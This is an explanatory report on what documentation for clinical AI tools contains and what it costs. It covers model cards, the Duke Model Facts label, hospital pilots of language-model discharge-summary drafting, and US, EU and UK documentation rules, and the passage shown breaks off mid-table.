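# Documentation of Clinical AI Models: What It Must Contain, What It Costs and Whether Clinicians Use It

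## What clinical model documentation is and who it is for

Clinical model documentation is the written account of a medical AI tool that its developers give to the people who buy, approve or use it, and sometimes to the patients whose care it affects. It usually takes the form of a model card, a short structured document that sets out a model's purpose, data, performance, limits and upkeep. Researchers, mostly at Google, proposed model cards for machine learning in general in 2018, and a team at Duke University adapted the idea into a one-page version for doctors in 2020. A US government rule published in January 2024 required certified health record software to display 31 such items, called source attributes, about predictive tools. The government repealed the requirement in October 2026. The Duke page described a model that outputs a patient's risk of sepsis as a number, but hospitals are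 now also adopting language models that write prose for the health record.

### A tool that drafts discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary so that the next doctor knows what happened and what remains to be done. April Liang, a hospital physician quoted in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), says this takes 15 to 30 minutes per patient. In August 2025, Stanford began piloting its own drafting tool, MedAgentBrief, on a 24-bed unit. Each night, the tool ran patients' admission notes and daily progress notes through Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each morning the unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email. Using the drafts was optional, and the physicians used text from them in 57% of 384 discharges.

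The physicians also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations (invented content) in 2. They judged that 88 could not have caused harm even if left unedited. One physician rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm because it recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course. The tablets were a precaution for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk. The physicians had chosen to use most of the 100 drafts, so the figures are weak evidence about the drafts they did not use.

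Stanford switched off MedAgentBrief in April 2026, before moving to a similar tool from the company that supplies its record system. Documentation starts to matter with that change, because the hospital built MedAgentBrief and knew how it worked, but it knows about a vendor's tool only what the vendor writes down and what it can find out by testing. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen. The drafting tool there came from Epic, the record software company, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the hospital could not replace with another model. Epic also kept the exact prompt (the standing instructions to the model) secret, so the researchers could publish only a general description of it.

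A doctor reading such a draft would first want to know what information the tool uses. In Groningen, the model received laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings only if someone had mentioned them in a note, and a doctor unaware of this has no particular reason to look for a missing result. The doctor would also want to know what the tool tends to leave out. At Stanford, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the gaps were mostly in plans for stable chronic conditions, doubt between competing diagnoses, and details that the draft mentioned without enough emphasis. The hospital would want to know which specialties and languages the developer tested, which version it is buying, and who will warn it when the underlying model changes.

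### From model cards to Model Facts

The format for answering such questions began outside medicine. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, started from failures that had come to light only after release, among them commercial face recognition systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women. They proposed that every released model carry a record of one to two pages in nine sections:

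- model details: who made it, when, which version, what type of model
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors: the groups of people, instruments and settings across which performance may vary
- metrics, and the thresholds at which the model's score triggers a decision
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
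- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" based its entry for out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys. Reporting performance by group was central to the proposal, since a model can do well on average while failing a minority badly. The paper accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in any detail, and it did not ask companies to reveal proprietary techniques. Its two sample cards described a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments.

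The medical version grew out of a question about using a model for something other than its agreed purpose. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe the episode in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. Their group at Duke had built a model to predict, at admission, whether a patient would die during the hospital stay. Everyone had agreed that it would be used to prompt early conversations about the goals of care and early involvement of palliative care. Then, in a discussion of workflow, someone asked whether the model could also decide who should go to intensive care.

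It could not, because the model had learned from patients who received treatment. A low predicted risk may mean that patients of that kind usually survive because doctors treat them aggressively. An earlier pneumonia model, for example, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a score to ration intensive care would withhold the treatment that made the score low. The Duke group put a warning against this use on a one-page fact sheet. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes the sheet as the first formal effort of its kind in health care.

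The sheet became the "Model Facts" label. Sendak and colleagues gave it sections for the model's name, locale and version; a summary; how the model calculates its score; validation and performance; uses and directions; warnings; and other information. Their example is a label for a sepsis model. According to its warnings, clinicians should use the model only in settings where the developers evaluated it, stop using it for a patient after a first episode of sepsis, not use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and never let it assign treatment automatically. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with results from its own patients, much as hospitals publish local figures on antibiotic resistance.

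The Model Facts label deliberately copies the layout of product information for food, drugs and devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, has used Drug Facts labels on over-the-counter medicines since 1999, and these were inspired by nutrition labels (Yoo, Stroud and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*). Researchers later designed "drug facts boxes", which also give study results, for prescription medicines, and have tested these boxes in several randomised trials. The Model Facts label looks similar but lacks that evidence. Sendak and colleagues wrote that their design needed rigorous testing and that they did not mean hospitals to adopt it at once. Duke went on to write such sheets for its own machine learning projects (*Accelerating health system innovation*).

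### Four documents that people confuse

| Document | Who writes it | What it covers | Readers in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | An AI laboratory | A general-purpose model and its safety tests | The public, policymakers, companies building on the model |
| Model card, including the Model Facts label | The developer of a clinical product, or the hospital that built it | One product and its intended use | People who choose, approve or use the product |
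| Regulatory label or instructions for use | The manufacturer, to a regulator's requirements | A medical device within its authorised purpose | The device's users and the regulator |
| Journal report | Researchers | One study, in one place, over one period | Other researchers, guideline writers |

The names of these documents are used loosely. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls Anthropic's document for those models a "200+ page model card", though it is a system card and about a hundred times the length that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 describes the tests the company ran before release, with coding, long tasks and dangerous capabilities prominent among them. Some of this material relates to health, and one Anthropic system card has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating.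 But these are tests of a general model that anyone might use, and a hospital cannot infer from them how often a discharge summary tool built on that model will omit a course of antibiotics.

Regulatory documents exist only where a regulator has jurisdiction. Mehri and colleagues consider the Groningen tool not to be a medical device under European rules, because it supports documentation and makes no diagnostic or treatment decisions. If they are right, nobody has to give the hospital the instructions for use that a device maker must supply, and a voluntary model card may be the only documentation it receives. Where regulatory documents do exist, a model card supplements them. Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026), in *AID-RT*, state that their model card for radiotherapy neither fulfils nor replaces any regulatory requirement.

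Journal reports usually contain the best evidence, but they too make poor labels. The Groningen study follows DECIDE-AI, a reporting checklist for early clinical evaluations of AI, and gives far more detail than any card would. But it evaluated unedited drafts, while doctors there must review and edit each draft in routine use, so its results don't describe the tool as doctors now use it. Sendak and colleagues also noted that people often use models without consulting the original paper, and argued that the essential information should accompany the model.

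### Who might read them

A clinician treating a patient would use the document to decide whether the tool suits that patient and how carefully to check its output. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed a model card, a Model Facts label and a research reporting checklist to eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most wanted above all to compare their patient with the people in the training data, and they wanted warnings specific enough to act on. As an example of what goes wrong without such information, the researchers report that others had used INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after curative treatment, to choose the initial treatment, and got inadequate recommendations. Eighteen of the 26 clinicians invited did not take part, so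 those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most. The interviews also don't show whether clinicians open such documents on a working day, which is disputed.

A hospital's governance committee approves, restricts and monitors AI tools. Sendak and colleagues compare it to the committees that oversee a hospital's medicines. It would use the card to set conditions, such as which wards may use the tool and what review step is required, to plan a test on the hospital's own patients, and to notice when a new version makes that test out of date. At Duke, a committee of administrative, medical and nursing leaders monitors the sepsis tool.

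Purchasers use the documentation to compare products, which works only if vendors fill in the same entries in the same way. This tends to make model cards longer. The radiotherapy card has 198 fields, 131 of them compulsory. Companies that reviewed it asked for looser rules on model design and training data to protect proprietary information. The working group made contact details and some design fields optional but kept the main facts about training data compulsory. A regulator would check the developer's claims against the evidence behind them and, after an incident, trace the fault to a version of the model.

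Mitchell and colleagues included patients among the original intended readers, hoping that people affected by a model might use its card to seek a remedy. Yoo and colleagues built phone-sized prototype labels for two heart tools (a smartwatch detector of irregular rhythm and a predictor of low blood pressure during surgery) and showed them to 18 heart patients. The patients wanted more detail and cared about who vouched for the tool, for instance whether a regulator had cleared it. The original card's nine sections do not include this.

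### The measures a card reports

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients for sepsis, and 100 of them develop it. The model flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 80%. It leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 90%.

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability is called the positive predictive value. The model has raised 170 alerts, 80 true and 90 false, so its positive predictive value is 47%. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to 14%. The drop occurs only because sepsis is rarer on that ward, so a positive predictive value is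 of little use to another hospital unless the developer also reports how common the condition was among the test patients.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match the rate at which patients actually develop the condition. If a model assigns a 20% risk to a large group of patients, about 20 in every 100 of them should go on to have the condition. When doctors act on every risk above a fixed threshold, a badly calibrated model can lead them to act on too many or too few patients, even if it ranks patients correctly by risk.

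The most familiar performance figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Halving every predicted risk would make accurate predictions badly wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. The AUC also does not depend on how common the condition is. Sendak and colleagues concluded that it gives clinicians no guidance on how to respond to an alert.

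### What changes with a language model

All these measures require a single output that later events prove right or wrong. A drafted summary makes many statements and leaves out many more facts, and usually no later event shows whether an omission mattered, so evaluators count errors instead. The paper on Stanford's tool, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), separates errors of omission, where vital information is missing, from errors of commission, where the text contradicts the record or makes something up. The two types roughly correspond to missed cases and false alarms.

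The counts depend heavily on what the checker can see. In Groningen, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by the model, without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both, and the raters reported no hallucinations. They did not have the patients' full records, so they could catch implausible statements but would have struggled to catch plausible false ones. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries built into record software, reports such an error. The summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" where the notes had "moderate". Despite the equal medians in Groningen, 20 model summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those lacked the clinical course. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health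 Record–Based Large Language Model* measured editing instead, and found that physicians changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of text by other physicians. Because studies use different measures, honest cards for two drafting tools may have no number in common.

Intended use is also harder to define for an assistant built on a large language model than for a sepsis score, which does one thing. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 staff used for 14,910 conversations in five months. In the pilot, summarising, looking things up and drafting notes made up just over 70% of use, and other tasks made up the rest.

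The base model usually belongs to another company. Hospital projects on discharge summaries have used Gemini 2.5 Pro at Stanford, GPT-4o in Groningen and, in a study described in Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?*, GPT-4o-mini. When the Stanford team ran its workflow on several base models, accuracy and cost per patient varied. The supplier can also send some requests to a different model. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) studied the first release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which a safety filter passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a clinical product relies on a similar arrangement, some of its answers may come from a model that the product's developer never tested.

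Test results can also be out of date by the time they are published. Researchers collected the model's answers for *Accuracy, readability, and bias of GPT-4o mini responses to oculoplastic patient questions* on a single day in September 2024, revised the manuscript about two years later, and warned that the findings might no longer hold.

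## What United States law requires

No single American law sets out what the maker of a clinical AI tool must write down. The duties depend on what the tool does, who sells it and who uses it. A developer or hospital can find them by asking three questions in order:

1. Is the tool a medical device? If it is, FDA rules on labelling apply, whatever software the tool runs in.
2. Does it come as part of certified health IT, meaning health record software certified under a voluntary federal programme? If it does, the developer must give users its source attributes, but only until 28 December 2026.
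3. Does a civil-rights rule or a state law cover its use? These laws mostly bind the hospital or the clinician, and few of them call for a document.

The answer to more than one of the three questions can be yes for the same tool. A sepsis alert inside a hospital's record system may be both a device and part of certified health IT, and the hospital that acts on it also has civil-rights duties. The answer can also be no to all three, and this will be true of more tools from the end of December.

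### What HTI-1 required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme. Joining is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software for certain Medicare programmes, so a company that sells record systems to hospitals has little choice but to join. On 9 January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024). It based the rule on the health IT statutes and on executive orders by President Biden, including one on racial equity and one on AI. ONC wanted to help hospitals identify predictive tools that were fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, written for people who manage health records, treats the required information as a minimum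 that developers could expand into fuller model cards.

HTI-1 took effect on 11 March 2024, a month after the date printed in the rule, and developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

The rule covered two kinds of decision support. Evidence-based tools apply rules that people wrote, such as a guideline's reminder that a patient is due for a follow-up visit. The rule covered these only if the software actively presented them to a user. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a tool that started an action without the user's knowledge was out of scope. Predictive decision support interventions learn relationships from training data and output a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The category depended on how the developer had built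 the tool, not on its complexity, so even a five-variable risk score that statisticians had fitted to old patient records was predictive.

Only the developer of the certified software had to supply information, and only about tools it supplied as part of that software. This included another company's model if the developer offered it as part of the software, but not a model that the hospital had built or had bought separately and connected to the health record. For the hospital's own tools, the software had to provide fields where the hospital could enter the same information, but nobody had to fill them in, so a hospital running its own sepsis model, as Duke does, could have left them blank.

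For predictive tools, the 31 source attributes fell into nine categories:

- **Details and output (4):** the developer's name and contact details; who funded the technical work; what value the tool outputs; whether that output is a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, analysis or something else
- **Purpose (4):** intended use; intended patients; intended users; the role in the decision, for example whether the tool informs a clinician's judgement or replaces it
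- **Cautioned out-of-scope use (2):** tasks, situations or populations for which the developer warns against the tool; known risks and limitations
- **Development and inputs (4):** which patients the developer included in and excluded from the training data; whether the tool uses race, sex, age or certain other personal data as inputs; how representative the training data are; how relevant they are to the setting where hospitals will use the tool
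- **Fairness process (2):** how the developer tried to make the output fair; how it tried to manage or reduce bias
- **External validation (4):** where someone tested the tool on data from another source; who did so; how representative those data were; how the test worked
- **Performance figures (5):** validity and fairness on data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness on outside data; references to studies of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay
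- **Maintenance (4):** how and how often the developer monitors validity; validity on local data; how and how often it monitors fairness; fairness on local data
- **Updates (2):** how and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance after finding a problem

Much of this matches the original model card, but the entries on funding, outcomes and local data go beyond it. HTI-1 set no minimum performance, so a developer with a weak model could comply by describing the weakness. ONC did not approve models or check whether a hospital should buy them.

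Evidence-based tools had a list of 13 attributes. The first four were a citation for the research or guideline behind the tool, the developer, the funder and the dates of release and revision. The other nine recorded whether the tool used data on patients' race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and assessments of health status.

The software had to give access to complete, current descriptions in plain language to at least a limited set of users identified by the hospital, but not to every clinician. Those users also had to be able to edit the entries and add their own. If the developer had no external validation, no results on outside data or no results on local data, the software had to indicate that the information was unavailable. A notice that external validation is missing is useful to a hospital committee because it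 shows that the tool has not been tested on patients from elsewhere.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage risk. For each predictive tool it supplied, a developer had to analyse and reduce risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. It also had to have governance policies, including policies on how it acquired and used data. Only a summary of these practices had to be public, but the developer had to keep both the summary and the source attributes up to date. HTI-1 gave patients, and hospitals comparing products before purchase, no right to see the source attributes.

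### How HTI-1 reached language models

HTI-1 had no separate list for language models, but its definition was wide enough to include many of them. A language model learns relationships from training data, so it met the definition if its output supported a decision. An assistant in the health record that suggests diagnoses clearly did. A tool that drafts discharge summaries was a harder case. Its vendor could say that it only saves typing, but choosing which facts from a hospital stay to include is a kind of analysis, and the next doctor will make decisions based on the summary.

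Where the definition did apply, some entries were hard to fill in. A health record company that builds on another firm's general model seldom knows whose writing went into the training data or how well the data represent a given hospital's patients. HTI-1 let developers mark external validation as unavailable, but not the entries on training data. The performance entries were also a problem because ONC did not say which of the competing measures for drafted summaries counted as "validity". Two vendors could therefore both comply with figures that a hospital could not compare.

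### What HTI-5 removes

The office, then calling itself ASTP/ONC, proposed the repeal on 29 December 2025 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) and took comments until 27 February 2026. The proposal went far beyond AI. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) counts 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria marked for removal and seven, including decision support, for revision.

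ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026 and published it on 28 October. The rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, according to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC abandoned 20 of its planned removals but went ahead with repealing the model card requirements.

The office set the effective date at 60 days after publication on 28 October. The sixtieth day is a Sunday, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office, gives the date as Monday 28 December 2026. Three of the rule's amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The decision-support changes do not appear to be among them. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had them taking effect with the rule, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the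 repeal, gives 28 December. Until that day, the source attributes remain a condition of certification. A hospital that wants a record of its vendor's entries should copy them before then, since the vendor may stop updating or showing them afterwards.

Pennic lists four provisions that go:

- § 170.315(b)(11)(iv), which contains the lists of source attributes
- § 170.315(b)(11)(v), which governs access to them and editing
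- § 170.315(b)(11)(vi), the risk-management duty
- § 170.402(b)(4), the duty to keep reviewing and updating the attributes and risk practices

The removal is complete for predictive tools but less certain for evidence-based tools, because paragraph (iv) listed the attributes for both. If ONC deleted the whole paragraph, as Pennic's list implies, the 13 attributes for evidence-based tools are also gone, including the citation to the guideline behind an alert. But Pennic describes the change as the end of model cards for predictive tools, and Nonalgorithmic also mentions only predictive tools. The amended wording of § 170.315(b)(11) settles the question, and developers of rule-based alerts should read it before removing any citations.

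The decision-support criterion remains in shorter form. ONC's proposal kept the requirement that users be able to select evidence-based tools and cut from it only a reference to drug-interaction and allergy checks, which another criterion covers. Certified software will therefore still have to offer decision support after December, but with much less obligation to explain it.

### ONC's grounds and the objections

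Part of the case for repeal was political. When it adopted HTI-1, ONC had cited Biden's orders on equity and AI, and President Trump revoked both in January 2025. To support the repeal, ASTP/ONC instead cited two 2025 orders, one on cutting the private cost of federal regulation and one on removing barriers to competition. HTI-1 kept its legal basis after the revocation because the office had also relied on statutes, which Trump's orders could not change. ONC still had to propose the repeal, invite comments and respond to them.

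The other grounds concerned cost and usefulness. Developers had told the office that one part of the criterion was expensive and of doubtful value. Their software had to support predictive tools that used any item in the federal standard set of health data, although some items, such as the type of a patient's phone number, would hardly ever help to predict anything. This complaint is fair, but it concerns the data that software must be able to feed into a tool, so the office could have dropped that part and kept a model card requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* identifies two grounds that apply to the cards themselves, a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and consistency with the White House's wish to deregulate AI.

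According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the burden of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Tom Keane, the National Coordinator, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". In the text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC adds that lower barriers to certification will bring more competitors into the market and so give hospitals more choice.

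A large majority of those who commented on the model cards opposed the repeal, including California's attorney general. Some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because the people who need the information are those who govern, buy and check the safety of a hospital's tools. HTI-1's design gives this argument some support, since it guaranteed access to a limited set of identified users, which suits a committee better than a ward. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that the attributes were not useful. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement.

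The objectors offered less defense of how widely the requirement applied. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* describes the model card provisions as narrow, but among the few federal transparency rules for AI in health care. The provisions had never required source attributes for tools that hospitals built or bought separately.

ONC's third reason, that other federal rules deal with the safety of algorithms, holds only for tools that those rules cover.

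### When the FDA has a say

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software that supports clinical decisions out of the definition of a medical device. To qualify, a tool must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
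- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It enables that professional to review independently the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The last condition matters most for documentation. The FDA explains how it applies the test in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The guidance does not bind companies, but it indicates when the agency is likely to act. To meet the condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, and the inputs the tool needs. It should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data the developer used and how well the tool performed in validation. The software should show the clinician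 what is missing or unusual in the patient's data.

This comes close to a model card, and it gives developers who want to avoid device regulation a reason to write one. However, the FDA does not receive or check the document when a developer decides that its tool is exempt. A developer who writes nothing breaks no separate documentation rule, but it weakens its claim to the exemption and may be selling an unauthorised device.

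Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options was usually a device. In the 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The agency still considers time-critical tools devices, because a clinician facing an emergency has no time to examine the basis of an alert and will tend to follow it. By that reasoning, many sepsis alerts need authorisation, including some that hospitals run inside their record systems.

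Language models make independent review difficult. A model can produce a fluent rationale for its suggestion, but the rationale is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. A tool that quotes and links to the guideline passage it relied on, and shows which entries in the record it used, gives the clinician something to check, so it has a stronger case than a tool that offers only its own explanation. The FDA's recommendations describe algorithms with a stated logic and a known development dataset, and the maker of a product built on someone else's general model may be unable to provide either.

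Tools that draft or summarise notes may be exempt on other grounds. The Cures Act also excludes software for administrative support, and software that stores, transfers or displays patient records without interpreting them for diagnosis or treatment. A tool that drafts discharge summaries by restating the notes probably qualifies. If the vendor adds a feature that proposes a diagnosis the notes do not contain, the tool has to meet the four conditions above to stay exempt. The exemption for clinical decision support covers only recommendations to health professionals, so software that advises patients directly cannot use it.

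A product that is a medical device must carry labelling with its intended use, directions and warnings, and the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for many of the devices it authorises. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends what developers should submit about an AI device and what they should tell its users. An appendix contains a sample model card that covers the device, its intended use, development data, performance and limitations. The card is an optional way to organise this information. The agency planned to finalise the guidance in its 2026 financial year. Draft guidance does not set agency policy, so a manufacturer should check the FDA's guidance database for a final version before copying the sample.

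### The nondiscrimination rule

The other rule ONC pointed to comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. In May 2024 HHS issued a regulation with a provision, 45 CFR § 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital or other covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions, such as a paper flowchart or a language model that suggests treatments.

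Section 92.210 prohibits covered organisations from discriminating through such tools on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. These two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. Litigation over the same regulation has concerned its protections for gender identity, and the section remains in force.

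The rule does not require vendors to write documentation or hospitals to publish it. Documentation matters because a hospital's efforts must be "reasonable". HHS said that in judging those efforts it may consider whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer had provided information about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. The source attributes supplied that information about discrimination. One stated whether the tool used race, sex, age and similar data as inputs, and several others dealt with fairness. After 28 December hospitals must still look for these inputs, but they no longer have one guaranteed way of finding them.

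Language models make this search even harder. A hospital can check a sepsis score's list of input variables for race or age. A drafting tool takes whole notes as input, and these regularly mention a patient's age, sex and ethnicity, whether or not anyone meant the model to use them. A hospital that takes the provision seriously would have to treat most such tools as using protected characteristics, at least where they support clinical decisions, and then test whether the output differs between groups. A model card could report such a test, but HHS does not require it.

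### State laws

Most state laws on AI in care require someone to tell the patient. They seldom require a developer to explain the model.

In California, Assembly Bill 3030 has applied since 1 January 2025. A hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information must include a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. This exemption gives hospitals where doctors already approve each draft reply a reason to keep doing so.

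Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. The state's House Bill 149, in force since 1 January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's service or treatment by the date of the service, except in an emergency. Utah requires people in licensed occupations to disclose generative AI in high-risk interactions, including those involving health information.

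Two states have come closer to requiring documentation. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. It applies to systems for public use, and the law does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public. A drafting tool that only doctors use therefore appears to be exempt, even though the same company's general chatbot is covered. The summary may help a hospital learn what data its vendor's base model was trained on, but it contains nothing about clinical performance.

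Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of high-risk systems, including those that substantially affect access to health care, to give their customers documentation of each system's purpose, training data, evaluation and known risks of discrimination. The original version already exempted health providers covered by the federal privacy law when a clinician must act on an AI recommendation for it to take effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 and came under continuing pressure to rewrite the Act. Developers selling in Colorado should therefore check the current text rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

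In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

### Language-model tools with no federal documentation duty

From 28 December 2026, federal law requires documentation for a language-model tool only if the tool is a medical device. The table shows how this applies to common products.

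| What the tool does | Federal duty to document it |
|---|---|
| Drafts or summarises notes for a clinician to edit | None, so long as it does not interpret the record for diagnosis or treatment |
| Searches the record or looks up guidelines for staff | None |
| Drafts replies to patients for a clinician to approve | None for routine messages |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments whose basis the clinician can check | None, though the FDA expects the developer to explain that basis |
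| Suggests diagnoses or treatments whose basis the clinician cannot check | Device labelling |
| Interprets images or monitor signals, or warns of an emergency | Device labelling |
| Advises patients directly on diagnosis or treatment | Usually device labelling, if the developer sells it for that purpose |

The hospital's duty under Section 1557 applies to any of these tools that supports clinical decisions, but it does not require the vendor to supply anything.

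The same base model can appear in every row, because a product's legal status depends on the purpose for which the developer offers it. This test is hard to apply to general assistants, which staff may use to summarise a chart and then to ask what is wrong with the patient. A developer that has promoted its assistant only for paperwork will say it never intended the second use. The statement of intended use is therefore the entry with the most legal weight. The developer writes it, and for most of these tools no federal rule now requires the developer to show it to the hospital.

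## What European and British rules require

In the European Union, as in the United States, a developer first has to work out whether its tool is a medical device. The answer matters more in the EU because a device that needs outside approval will usually also count as a "high-risk" system under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its maker will then have to document it under both the device rules and the AI Act. The device rules already apply, but the AI Act's documentation duties for devices start on 2 August 2028, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the National Health Service (NHS) in England requires safety documents even for software that is not a device.

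### When a language-model tool is a device

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, also excludes software that only stores or transmits data or performs a simple search.

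A tool that drafts discharge summaries does more than that, so whether it is a medical device depends on its purpose. Mehri and colleagues consider the Groningen tool not to be a device, which is defensible as long as the vendor claims only to support documentation. If the vendor adds a feature that flags an untreated abnormal result, the tool has a medical purpose.

EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for recommendations whose basis a clinician can check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it does not act directly on the body.

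The MDR sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has authorised. Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs this outside assessment. Almost any product that uses a language model to suggest diagnoses or treatments will therefore be high-risk.

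Tools that are not medical devices usually fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules unless their use is listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency patient triage and systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health services.

Hospitals that build devices for their own patients can use an exemption in the MDR. To use it, they must show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs, keep documentation of the design and performance, and publish a declaration. Because no notified body is involved, these devices also appear to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

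### What the maker of a high-risk tool must document

The AI Act requires two documents. Article 11 requires technical documentation to show regulators and notified bodies that the product complies. Annex IV lists its contents, and the maker must write it before selling the product, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. Article 13 requires instructions for use, which go to the "deployer", the organisation or professional using the system. In a hospital, the deployer is normally the hospital itself.

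| Subject | Technical documentation, for authorities and notified bodies | Instructions for use, for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose | Maker, intended purpose, version and its relation to earlier versions | Maker's contact details and intended purpose |
| Design | General logic, main design choices and trade-offs, computing resources | Information that helps users interpret the output, where applicable |
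| Other companies' models | Which pre-trained models the maker used, and how it adapted them | No specific entry |
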